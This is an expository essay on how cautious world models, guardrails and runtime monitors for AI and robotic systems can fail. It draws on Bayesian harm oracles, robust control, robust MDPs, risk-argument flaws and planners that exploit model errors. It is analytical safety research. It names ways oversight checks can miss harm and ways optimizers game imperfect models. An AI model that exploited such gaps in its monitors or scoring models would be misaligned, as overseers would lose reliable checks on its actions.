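Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, use Bayesian inference to build a guardrail that blocks an AI system's dangerous actions. Each theory of the world gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. Averaging these probabilities could let a majority of mistaken theories outvote the true one, so the guardrail relies on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible:

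1. Rank the theories by posterior probability.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it.
3. Block the action if any of the remaining theories puts the probability of harm above a chosen threshold.

Let P(τ*) be the prior probability of the true theory τ*. If α < δ·P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times:

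true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept.

The proof relies on the probability that a true theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior being at most δ. If the posterior never falls that low, it always exceeds α, so the theory passes step 2 and the maximum includes its estimate. The observations don't have to be independent. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues also prove a version that uses the single theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability, but it holds only after enough data, and they don't show how much is enough.

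In one experiment, an agent with the guardrail played a ten-armed bandit that exploded when a reward was too high. There were 1,024 candidate reward rules, including the true one. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little. With α near 1, explosions were common. A 95 percent guarantee would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

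The guarantee can fail if the true theory isn't among the candidates. Suppose tails is the harmful outcome for the fair coin, and the candidates again put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.7, with equal priors. After 100 typical tosses, a guardrail with α = 0.004 drops the 0.2 model, because its posterior is about 1 in 800,000. The remaining model puts the probability of harm at 0.3, when it is really 0.5. The more cautious model put it at 0.8, which would have been a valid upper bound, but it was dropped because it predicted the tosses less well overall.

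Bengio and colleagues observe that, with independent data, the posterior then converges on the theories closest to the truth, but the example shows that the bound on harm can still fail. They list as an open problem how to work with partial theories, which needn't describe the whole world correctly. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses are one attempt to do this.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that would predict and explain without pursuing goals, with a Bayesian posterior over theories at its core. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) addressed a different danger: a network trained to approximate this posterior could make coordinated errors that let harm past the guardrail. They prove that the probability of training such a network is at most C·R. R is the largest share, before training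 begins, of dangerous networks at any level of training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. They argue that C·R should be small, but acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice.

The 2026 theorem remains vulnerable to misspecification because it measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. Bengio and colleagues state that the posterior can be wrong if the model class, the prior or the data are inadequate. They still require the class to contain a correct causal model. They defend this requirement by proposing a class that includes computer programs of any length and is broad enough to express every known scientific theory.

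Such a broad class is more likely to include the truth, but a prior that favours short programs may give the truth very little weight. If every extra bit halves the prior, a true theory that is 1,000 bits long starts with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹. The 2024 guardrail would need an even smaller α to keep its guarantee. It would then have to take into account almost any theory the data hadn't flatly contradicted, and some of those theories would probably predict harm from every action.

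## How cautious can a model be before its guarantees are useless?

A guardrail that blocks every action satisfies its safety guarantee but is useless. Control engineers faced a milder form of this problem long before AI researchers did. They design controllers, which steer a machine by comparing what it is doing with what it should be doing. The equations they work from always leave something out, such as the bending of a robot's arm or a delay in a valve. Robust control, the branch of the field that designs for these omissions, shows quite precisely how much performance a controller loses by being cautious.

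### Optimal for the model

By the 1970s, engineers could calculate the best controller for a linear model of a machine under a given measure of performance. When sensors measure the machine's entire state, this controller tolerates a good deal of error in the model. For example, the machine stays stable even if its motor is only half as strong as the model assumes. Sensors rarely measure everything, so engineers add a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates the state from noisy measurements. They call the combination LQG, for linear-quadratic-Gaussian. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, showed that there is no amount of model error, however small, that every LQG controller is sure to tolerate.

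The proof is a small example with two state variables. If the motor is m times as strong as the model assumes, the system can be stable only if

m < 1 + 1/(d·f), where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

q is the design's weight on accuracy relative to effort, and σ is the intensity of the random disturbances in the model. When both are 1, d and f are about 4.24, so a motor 5.6 percent stronger than expected makes the system unstable. When both are 1,000, a motor 0.09 percent stronger than expected is enough to do so.

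Doyle claimed that engineers have to test the margin of each LQG design, not that most LQG controllers are this fragile. He also suggested adding fictitious noise to the model. In a variant of his example where disturbances act only through the motor, raising their assumed intensity from 1 to a million raises the upper limit on m from 1.08 to about 6. The added noise makes the model less accurate but the controller much safer to use on a real machine.

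### Stable by proof, unstable in simulation

Adaptive controllers adjust their own settings while they run, but their stability proofs still rely on assumptions about the machine. Around 1980, several researchers proved that such controllers would keep a machine stable even if the designer didn't know its exact parameters. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues examined the assumptions behind these proofs in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1983). The designer had to know an upper limit on the complexity of the machine's equations and, in most cases, exactly how its response falls off at high frequencies. The proofs also did not account for persistent outside disturbances.

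Engineers write a machine's response as a function of a variable s. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1, gives the response to a vibration of ω radians per second. The controller in the counterexample treats the machine as 2/(s + 1), which takes about a second to respond. The simulated machine's response has an extra factor, 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which delays slow movements by only about an eighth of a second.

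Rohrs and colleagues gave this machine a constant command and added a vibration of 8 radians per second to its output. The output seemed to settle into a steady wobble, but the feedback gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts to the output, kept drifting until the system became unstable. The drift comes from the adjustment rule, which changes each gain at a rate proportional to the error multiplied by another signal in the loop. When both contain the same vibration, their product usually has a nonzero average, so the gain keeps moving in one direction. A smaller vibration only postpones the failure. The time to failure is inversely proportional to the square of the vibration's amplitude, so halving the amplitude makes the system last four times as long.

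Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers couldn't use the existing adaptive algorithms with confidence. Anderson's *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory* describes their counterexample as an attempt to disqualify all such algorithms, and discusses remedies for this and other failures. Researchers laid the foundations of robust adaptive control in the same decade, but according to the thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, practically meaningful stability margins long remained an open problem. The thesis proposes a solution for linear machines whose full state can be measured.

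### The price of not knowing

Robust control asks the engineer to specify in advance how wrong the model may be at each frequency. A common way to do this is multiplicative uncertainty:

P̃ = (1 + W·Δ)·P.

P is the model of the machine, P̃ is the real machine, and W gives the largest relative error at each frequency. Δ represents everything the engineer doesn't know, and it can be any stable system that never amplifies a signal.

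Let T be the closed-loop response in the model, which is close to 1 at frequencies where the machine follows commands well and close to 0 where it barely responds. The textbook chapter *Uncertainty and Robustness* proves that a controller that is stable with P is stable with every P̃ exactly when

‖W·T‖ < 1,

meaning that the size of W(jω)·T(jω) stays below 1 at all frequencies. This is called the small-gain condition. A signal that leaves Δ travels around the loop and returns multiplied by −W·T. If it always comes back smaller, it dies out. If the condition fails, some permitted Δ makes the system unstable.

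Suppose W = s/10, so the model may be off by 10 percent at 1 radian per second and by 100 percent at 10. Let T = 1/(s/b + 1), where b is the bandwidth, roughly the highest frequency at which the machine still follows commands. Then

|W·T| = (ω/10)/√(1 + (ω/b)²),

which rises towards b/10 as ω increases. The condition therefore requires a bandwidth below 10 radians per second. After a sudden command, the machine will need more than a tenth of a second to make 63 percent of the change. If better measurements halve the error, so that W = s/20, the machine can respond twice as fast.

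The engineer also gives up some protection against disturbances. The fraction of a disturbance that remains after feedback is S = 1 − T. At frequencies where uncertainty forces T close to 0, S is close to 1, so the controller hardly reduces the disturbance.

The same test works on the machine in the Rohrs counterexample. Leaving out the extra factor causes a relative error of 13 percent at 1 radian per second and 100 percent at about 11, and W = s/7 bounds the error at every frequency. For a controller with a fixed feedback gain k, the model gives T = 2k/(s + 1 + 2k), and the small-gain condition certifies any k below 3.5. The engineer could therefore certify a gain of 1, which is well below that limit and would give the response speed that Rohrs and colleagues were aiming for.

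However, the machine remains stable until k reaches about 17, so the test rejects many controllers that would have worked. This happens because W is a crude bound, a straight line above the neglected error. If W matches the size of the error at each frequency, the test's limit rises to about 17. An engineer who knows more about the error can therefore recover most of the lost range without identifying the missing equations exactly.

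### Using what is known about the errors

A bound on the size of a model's error can still allow many errors that the real system can't have. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese, in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, point out that the uncertainty set defined by such a bound contains arbitrarily complex machines. Even if an engineer is unsure only about a robot's mass, the set includes many machines that differ from the robot in other ways, and the controller has to work for all of them.

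Structured uncertainty models errors in different components separately, which can avoid false warnings of instability. Suppose one warehouse robot follows another. An error in the leader's motor affects the follower, amplified ten times, but nothing the follower does affects the leader. The loop gain is then 10 for a suitable combination of signals, so by the ordinary small-gain test, an error of size 0.1 could make the pair unstable. But that error would have to carry a signal from the follower back to the leader. No such connection exists, so separate errors in the two robots can't form a loop.

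Engineers measure this with the structured singular value,

μ = 1/(size of the smallest error with the given structure that makes the loop unstable),

and set μ to 0 if no such error exists, as with the two robots. For errors of size up to 1, the system is stable if μ stays below 1 at every frequency. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, show that the simplest upper and lower bounds on μ can be arbitrarily far apart, so ignoring structure can cost any amount of performance.

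Computing μ exactly is NP-hard in general. Dahleh and colleagues describe a tighter upper bound, found by rescaling the signals between the separate errors. This bound is exact for up to three errors that can vary freely, but not for four or more. An upper bound is safe to use in a proof, though it may again reject a good controller.

### Planning with uncertain probabilities

In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action in each state, and the state and action determine the probability of each next state. A robust Markov decision process replaces this single distribution with a set of possible distributions, P(s, a), for each state s and action a. Appel and Kosoy note that this is equivalent to a two-player game in which an opponent picks a distribution from the set at every step.

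If the agent only needs to avoid failure, its robust value is the probability of surviving n steps that it can guarantee from state s:

Vₙ(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of Σ p(s′)·Vₙ₋₁(s′).

V₀ is 1 for safe states and 0 for failed ones, and failure is permanent. The formula works backwards from the end, using the best action against the worst permitted distribution at each step.

An interval Markov decision process gives a lower and an upper limit for each probability. Suppose a robot turns into an aisle, and the robust values of the three possible next states are already known.

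| Next state | Robust value | Limits on its probability | Probability in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear aisle | 0.9 | 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Blocked aisle | 0.6 | 0.04 to 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Crash | 0 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the worst case, each state first gets its lower limit, which uses 0.741 of the probability in total. The rest goes to the worst state until it reaches its upper limit, then to the next worst, and so on. The robust value of the turn is 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.816, compared with 0.884 under the most favourable distribution.

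This gap can grow quickly over many steps. If a machine fails with a probability between 0.001 and 0.01 at each step, its chance of surviving 100 steps is between

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 percent and 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90 percent.

A regulator that requires an 85 percent chance of survival has to reject this design, even though the design meets the requirement if its true failure rate is below about 0.0016. Rejecting it may be the right decision, but the calculation doesn't show that the design is bad. Like the infra-Bayesian agent that avoided rare traps, the regulator may be giving up something valuable to avoid a danger that doesn't exist.

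### When the worst cases can't all happen

Most methods for computing robust values assume rectangularity, meaning that the distributions for different states and actions can vary independently. The model therefore has to allow every combination of them. The assumption is named after the rectangle that two quantities fill when they vary independently over intervals.

Suppose a robot has a misaligned wheel, but nobody knows which way it pulls. The robot crashes on a left turn with probability θ and on a right turn with probability 0.1 − θ, where θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.1. It has to make one turn in each direction. Its chance of getting through both is

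(1 − θ)·(0.9 + θ),

which is at least 90 percent for every possible θ. A rectangular model also allows a 10 percent chance of a crash on both turns, which no wheel in this example could cause, so it guarantees only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent. If the requirement is 85 percent, the design fails even though it would pass with any possible wheel.

The proof is still sound, because the rectangular set includes all the real possibilities. Rectangularity also makes the calculation much easier, because we can find the worst distribution for each action separately. Without it, finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. In the example with 100 steps, rectangularity adds no pessimism, because a failure rate of 0.01 is the worst case at every step. It does add pessimism when a condition that makes one action dangerous makes another safe.

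Appel and Kosoy point out another common assumption, that each set is a ball around the prediction of the agent's training simulator. The guarantee then applies to the real system only if the simulator is accurate enough for the balls to contain the real probabilities.

### The freezing robot

Suppose a robot may plan a route only through places that nobody could have reached by the time it gets there. If people can walk at 1 metre per second in any direction, then after two seconds each person could be anywhere within 2 metres of where they started. In a hall where people stand 4 metres apart in a square grid, the areas they could have reached cover the whole floor after about 2.8 seconds. The robot can't plan any route that takes longer than that, so it stays where it is. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

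Predicting each person's path more accurately makes the circles smaller, but that may not be enough in a dense crowd. People get through crowds partly because others make room for them. If a model allows for everyone to keep walking as though the robot weren't there, the gap the robot needs may never open. Assuming people will step aside can solve this, but then the proof doesn't hold if someone looking at a phone fails to move.

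The passive safety property that Mitsch and colleagues proved avoids much of the problem because it only requires that the robot be able to stop before anyone reaches it. The robot doesn't need a guarantee in advance that the whole route will stay clear. At 1 metre per second it needs about 1.7 metres of clearance, and midway between two people standing 4 metres apart it has 2 metres on each side. It can start across the hall and slow down if someone comes closer.

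### Can caution replace prediction?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI expect a similar problem in any rich setting. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework was drafted, wrote the comment calling it "risible" to claim that useful sound over-approximations are feasible. He also objects that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to powerful general AI systems to argue that it is important. He would welcome a demonstration that proved him wrong.

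This is a fair objection to some of the advocacy, since each setting needs its own argument that a useful over-approximation exists.

In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, one reader considered an AI system that writes software. Some of its programs might contain zero-days, security flaws that the software's makers don't know about. A world model that can't distinguish these programs from safe ones has to treat them alike, however conservative it is. Suppose it puts the probability of a dangerous flaw between 0 and 20 percent for every program. A guardrail that blocks any program with an upper limit above 10 percent will block them all, and raising the threshold to 30 percent will allow them all. The reader thought telling the programs apart would probably require a model nearly as intelligent as the AI system itself.

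A defender of the framework replied that the model only has to predict the quantities in the safety specification, and only for outputs the AI system can produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the climate, and cryptographers can prove a protocol secure, under stated assumptions, without predicting what its users will do. The critic answered that those quantities may depend on almost anything else in the world. For example, predicting only the lower-case version of a text is about as hard as predicting the text.

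Making every interval wider makes the guardrail block more programs, but it doesn't help separate the safe ones from the dangerous ones. A verifier can still be useful if it recognizes enough safe programs to get the work done, even if it also rejects some safe ones. Some compilers, for example, reject any program they can't show to be free of certain memory errors. When they reject a harmless program, programmers rewrite it in a form the compiler can check. An AI system could likewise rewrite its code until it can supply a proof.

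The critic accepts that such checks can improve safety where formal tools already exist, and asks what a world model would add. The defender suggests a detailed model of the human body that could show whether a new chemical is harmful, but no such model exists yet. Programmers at least know ways to write software that is easy to check. The equivalent for conversation is much less clear, because even a harmless remark has no standard form that would let a verifier rule out a bad effect on the listener.

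### Making the worst case less bad

Engineers can sometimes narrow the domain by changing the environment so that a simpler model fits it. If a locked gate keeps people out of an aisle and nothing else in it moves, the robot's model can set the speed of obstacles to zero. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, the required clearance falls from 1.7 metres to 0.6. The proof now depends on the gate staying locked, which is much easier to check than a prediction of how people walk.

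Measurement can also shrink the uncertainty set. Suppose the machine with the uncertain failure rate really fails once in 1,000 steps. After 12,000 independent test steps with 12 failures, an engineer could say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.0016, which is just low enough to meet the 85 percent requirement. Such testing is practical if a failure means a dropped box, but nobody could justify it if a failure means a serious injury. The engineer would then have to estimate the rate from simulations or tests of separate parts.

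A shorter horizon makes a guarantee easier to prove. With a failure rate of up to 0.01 per step, the machine has at least an 85 percent chance of surviving 16 steps. Nora Ammann, who defends guaranteed safe AI, suggests letting an AI system run for a limited time, then shutting it down or switching it to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But the risk accumulates over repeated runs, so the worst-case probability of surviving six 16-step runs is only 38 percent.

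The shorter horizon therefore helps only if something useful happens between runs, such as a repair, a new measurement or a decision to stop. The danger must also end when the system stops running, which it doesn't if an AI system has released flawed software that other people keep using.

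## What can be done about events that the model leaves out?

A cautious model can protect people from a cause that nobody thought of, if its effects stay within the range the model allows for some quantity. Suppose an engineer never considers oil but allows the warehouse robot's braking deceleration to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1 metre per second squared. The proof then covers a floor where oil cuts the deceleration from 1 to 0.5. Other events don't act through any quantity in the model, and widening a range doesn't protect against them.

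### Unknown values and missing variables

The warehouse robot carries shelves, and if it brakes hard, a top-heavy shelf may fall on someone standing beside it. The robot's model contains positions, speeds and accelerations but no load, so no run of the model includes a falling shelf, however wide the engineer makes the ranges for braking power, walking speed and control delay. Wider ranges might even make the accident more likely, because a robot that allows for faster people brakes more often.

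Measurement can narrow the range of an unknown value. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of a car's wheel diameters, which the car needs to work out its speed. Their values are quite uncertain when the car starts, and become less so as it collects measurements. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) uses the term ontological uncertainty for ignorance of a relevant aspect that the model omits, and argues that this needs different remedies. It also concedes that the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty is blurred. For example, a model may omit oil as a cause but include the variable that oil pushes to an unusual value.

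### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

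The usual explanation is that the designers left out a reaction. They expected the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which fuses readily, but treated the lithium-7 as inert. A fast neutron can split lithium-7 and produce tritium too, which would have given the bomb more fuel than they had counted. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses the test as an example of a model that was too narrow even though its designers understood the underlying theory.

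Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, call this explanation false. When scientists at Los Alamos recalculated the explosion with modern codes, lithium-7 contributed little to the yield, and codes from Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, gave similar results. Physicists did know little about the lithium-7 reaction at the time, and their estimate of how much tritium it produces rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and think that nobody may ever know the real reason.

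If those equations were at fault, the designers may have included the right variables but given them the wrong values, and a wider range of values could have covered the result. After seventy years, weapons scientists still don't know whether the model left something out or used a wrong value.

### How small can a stated risk be?

A calculation of risk assumes that the calculation itself is sound. Ord and colleagues write X for a catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument that makes it look unlikely. Then

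P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A).

Suppose a proof puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, the analysis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The total is

10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶,

a thousand times the stated figure. A stronger proof that lowered the stated risk to 10⁻¹² would leave the total almost unchanged.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that top journals get. They define a sound argument as one with an adequate theory, an adequate model and a correct calculation. If these have probabilities of 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.99, the chance of a flaw is about 2 percent. Checking the proof by computer could make the calculation nearly certain to be correct, but the chance of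 a flaw would still be about 1 percent, almost all of it from the model.

Their main examples come from particle accelerators. One analysis put the chance that an accelerator at Brookhaven would produce a dangerous form of matter below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 percent chance of a flaw. Critics did find a flaw after the machine had run for five years. The argument treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody could have observed anything else. The corrected bound was even lower, at 10⁻¹² per year, so this flaw was harmless. For black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, a physicist quoted in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument about a new machine is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

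A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower, but a risk of 10⁻⁹ can rise far more than it can fall. A more serious difficulty is that nobody has a good way to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed. If that risk were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only 2 × 10⁻⁹. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this conditional risk is the hardest term to estimate, and say that a very low value needs its own argument.

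A second, independent argument can reduce the total risk. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But two proofs that use the same world model aren't independent, because whatever the model leaves out is missing from both.

### Counting types that nobody has seen

Records of past incidents contain some information about what they lack. Suppose a warehouse has logged 1,000 incidents, and 20 types of incident appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next incident will be of a new type is

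types seen once / number of incidents = 20/1,000 = 2 percent.

*Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the method to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. To see why it works, we can take one incident out of the log and check whether its type appears among the other 999. If it doesn't, the incident would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. Doing this for every incident gives 20 surprises in 1,000 trials.

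The estimate is too rough for very small risks. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts its worst-case mean squared error at slightly more than 0.6/n for n incidents. With 1,000 incidents, the typical error can therefore be as large as 2.5 percentage points, more than the estimate itself. Reducing the worst-case error to 0.1 percentage points would take about 600,000 incidents. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) cites a proof that nobody can learn the chance of a new type without assumptions about how common the different types are. The proof concerns error relative to the true chance, which matters when that chance is tiny.

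The method also assumes that incidents are like independent draws from a process that doesn't change. In *Just Wing It*, Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024) show that it can fail badly when each incident tends to resemble the last. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common types, and each incident has a 99 percent chance of repeating the previous one. A log of 1,000 incidents will contain about 11 types, most of them many times, so the estimate will usually be zero. But in the long run, about 99.9 percent of incidents will be of types that aren't in the log. Their correction leaves out a window of neighbouring incidents at a time instead of a single incident. The window has to be longer than the process's memory, and the process still has to be stable.

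New technology disrupts that stability. A log from before the warehouse bought robots contains no robot accidents, so its 2 percent can't be used to estimate how many there will be. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and think developers should assume that conditions will change. Their example is people driving more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them.

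The estimate also depends on how people choose to define a type. If they label every accident a "collision", no type appears only once and the estimate is zero, but if they define types by exact place and time, every accident is its own type and the estimate is 100 percent. Even a good estimate of how often new types will appear doesn't measure how much harm they will do.

### Leaving room for something else

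A Bayesian can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which states only that none of the listed models is true. In the example of the fair coin, whose candidate models gave heads a probability of 0.2 or 0.7, "something else" could get 1 percent of the prior, with the rest split equally between the two models. Updating on 50 heads in 100 tosses by Bayes' rule requires the probability of that result under "something else", which the hypothesis doesn't specify.

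The statistician could define "something else" as a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Each number of heads from 0 to 100 then has a probability of 1/101, and the posterior for "something else" rises from 1 percent to about 94 percent. This result shows that the other two models are bad, but the catch-all is now a specific model too. If the coin strictly alternated between heads and tails, this model's estimate of the bias would approach one half, and it would miss the pattern.

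Predicting harm is harder still. If nobody knows what the catch-all "something else" covers, the chance that it leads to harm could be anything from 0 to 1, whatever the AI system does. Giving it a 1 percent weight then raises the upper limit on the probability of harm by up to 1 percentage point for every action, including doing nothing. That increase doesn't help a guardrail tell a risky action from a safe one.

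Open-universe probability models are more informative. They don't fix in advance which objects exist, or how many. Suppose the number of people in an aisle follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.1, so the chance that someone is there is 9.5 percent. If a sensor that independently detects each person with probability 0.9 reports nobody, the number of people it has missed follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.01, so there is still a 1 percent chance that someone is there. The robot can therefore slow down in case there is a person whom no sensor has detected.

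Dalrymple and colleagues consider probabilistic programs, which can express models of this kind, promising for world modelling. But the modeller had to supply the concept of a person, along with a detection rate. The model can add a fifth person or a second forklift, but it can't add a falling shelf unless someone has described how shelves fall or given it building blocks for constructing new kinds of objects and behaviour. Even with building blocks, it can add only what they can express.

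### Making the world fit the model

If people can't list everything that might happen, they can limit the conditions in which the system operates. Developers of automated vehicles do this by defining an operational design domain, which limits driving to conditions such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly suggest that a specification could forbid moving a system beyond the domain where physical theories are known to be accurate.

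Such a limit excludes many events that nobody listed. A car that stays off mountain roads won't meet a rockfall there, even if its designers never thought of one. But a domain limited to dry motorways in daylight can still contain a mattress in the road. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) calls these surprises unknown scenarios, and notes that in a traditional vehicle the driver has to handle them. Developers of a driverless car have to find them in advance. The industry's SOTIF standard sets out a process for doing so, and according to *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020), developers can design for an unknown danger once they have identified it. However, they can't tell how many dangers remain just because they keep finding more.

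Changing the surroundings has a similar advantage. The locked gate that keeps people out of the robot's aisle also keeps out anything else that can't fit through or climb over it, so nobody needs to list everything that might get in. A physical barrier is therefore more useful against unknown events than a longer list of obstacles in the model. But the gate doesn't protect against a leaking roof or a fire in the robot's own battery, and it isn't an option for an AI system whose job is to talk to the public.

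### Detecting what the model can't explain

Runtime monitors can raise an alarm when an observation is impossible under the model or less likely than a threshold that engineers choose. The warehouse robot completes 576,000 control steps in an eight-hour shift. If the monitor raises an alarm for the least likely 1 in 1,000 observations, it will raise about 576 false alarms per shift even if the model is perfect. At 1 in 10 million, it will raise about one false alarm every 17 shifts, but it will miss milder signs of trouble.

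*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* proposes building a response to novelty into the world model. In its example, a delivery robot has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot's model predicts that a rarely used shortcut is safe, but the training data don't include the forklifts that drive there. A verifier that tracks how well the data cover each area would mark the shortcut as uncertified. If something blocks the corridor, a language model would revise the specification and write a new program to serve as the world model, and the verifier would check that program before the robot used it to plan.

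Rewriting the program could add a variable that the old model lacked, which widening a range can't do. No experiments have tested this proposal yet. The verifier would also check the new program against the specification, not against the warehouse. Low coverage is a warning only in unfamiliar places, so it wouldn't alert the robot to the first forklift to enter the main corridor.

### When harm comes first

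The robot's speed and distance readings can match the model even while a shelf is falling off it. A tilt sensor might detect the fall, but an engineer would probably install one only after thinking of falling shelves. The first sign of an error can also come too late to prevent harm, as in the Castle Bravo nuclear test, where the explosion was the first sign that the prediction was wrong.

Minor accidents can give an earlier warning. Ord and colleagues suggest that when a risk estimate also predicts how many minor accidents will happen, that number should be checked against the record. If the robot's model implies one near miss a month and workers report ten, the engineers have reason to stop the robot before anyone is hurt. This works only if the serious accident has a milder form that happens more often.

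Harmful effects are harder to detect when they are delayed. Suppose an AI system gives advice to 1,000 new people a day, and a harmful effect takes 30 days to appear. About 30,000 people will have received the advice before anyone shows signs of harm. If the developers start with 10 people a day, the number falls to 300. They can expand once the waiting period has passed without signs of harm, but they have to guess how long to wait for an effect that nobody has identified.

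## What happens when an optimizer plans against the model's errors?

Planning with a model adds a different risk from accidental errors, such as those caused by oil on a warehouse floor. A planner compares many possible plans in the model and picks the one with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick plans whose predicted results are too good. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it requires no intent to cheat. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) traces the problem back to evolutionary robotics in 1995, where controllers evolved in a simulator could fail on a physical robot. The term caught on after two papers on learned simulators in 2018 and 2019.

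### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose the warehouse robot's planner compares several equally good routes. The model's score for each route has an independent random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No single score is biased, but the highest one probably ranks first because of an error in its favor. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated that the highest score is too high by 0.85 on average with 3 options and by 1.54 with 10. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) gives the general formula, which multiplies the standard deviation of the errors by the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The average overestimate is about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2 for 1,000.

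The curse doesn't depend on the routes being equally good or the errors being normal. Write V for a route's true value and V̂ for its score, and let c be the route the planner chooses and b the one that is really best. Then

V̂(c) − V(c) ≥ V̂(c) − V(b) ≥ V̂(b) − V(b).

The first step holds because b is at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest score. If scores are unbiased, the last expression averages zero, so the planner's score for its choice is, on average, too high or at best correct.

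A planner overestimates its chosen option less when the options clearly differ in value. With three options whose true values are 1 apart, it finds the best one 73 percent of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their original article, which had given 0.22. Errors that affect every plan equally don't change the choice, so *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that use visual world models, looks only at the part of the error that varies between plans. If that part has size σ, the overestimate grows slowly with the number of options N, roughly as σ·√(2 ln N). Going from a thousand options to a million raises it only from 3.2σ to 4.9σ.

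A model's errors are usually larger where data are scarce, which makes longer searches more damaging. If the errors were the same size everywhere, the damage would be limited. Suppose 990 of 1,000 equally good routes are familiar and have errors of about 0.1, while the other 10 run through a little-used part of the building and have errors of about 1. The model's typical error across all routes is only 0.14, but the planner will pick one of the 10 unfamiliar routes about 99 times in 100 and overrate it by about 1.5.

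Smith and Winkler propose combining each score with a prior estimate and giving noisier scores less weight. If the prior and noise levels are right, this removes the average disappointment. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks where anyone would get the prior and noise levels. To use this method in the warehouse, someone would have to know which 10 routes the model predicts badly.

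### Why accuracy tests may give no warning

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case where the best treatment level is just below the maximum and the maximum has no benefit. The model misses the drop and recommends the maximum. If the true peak is at 98 percent of the maximum, the model predicts 99 percent of the best achievable benefit, but the real benefit is zero. The model is still accurate on average and well calibrated, because so few cases lie beyond the peak. Checking it on a separate sample doesn't help, since that sample has just as few cases there.

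*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated robots whose planners use a learned scoring network. In a drawer task, the network was 88 percent accurate on held-out data, but its scores for the planner's own proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. In a hopping task, the correlation was 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the planner's proposals. A test on ordinary data can therefore overstate or understate how well the network scores the planner's proposals.

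It would be better to test the model on plans that the planner proposes. *SAFER* (2026), which concerns automated driving, shows that with unlimited search, the loss from a bad choice is at most the model's error on the chosen plan plus its error on the truly best plan. In principle, the model has to be accurate about only those two plans, but nobody knows in advance which two they are, and retraining the model can change which plan the planner chooses.

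### The simulation lemma

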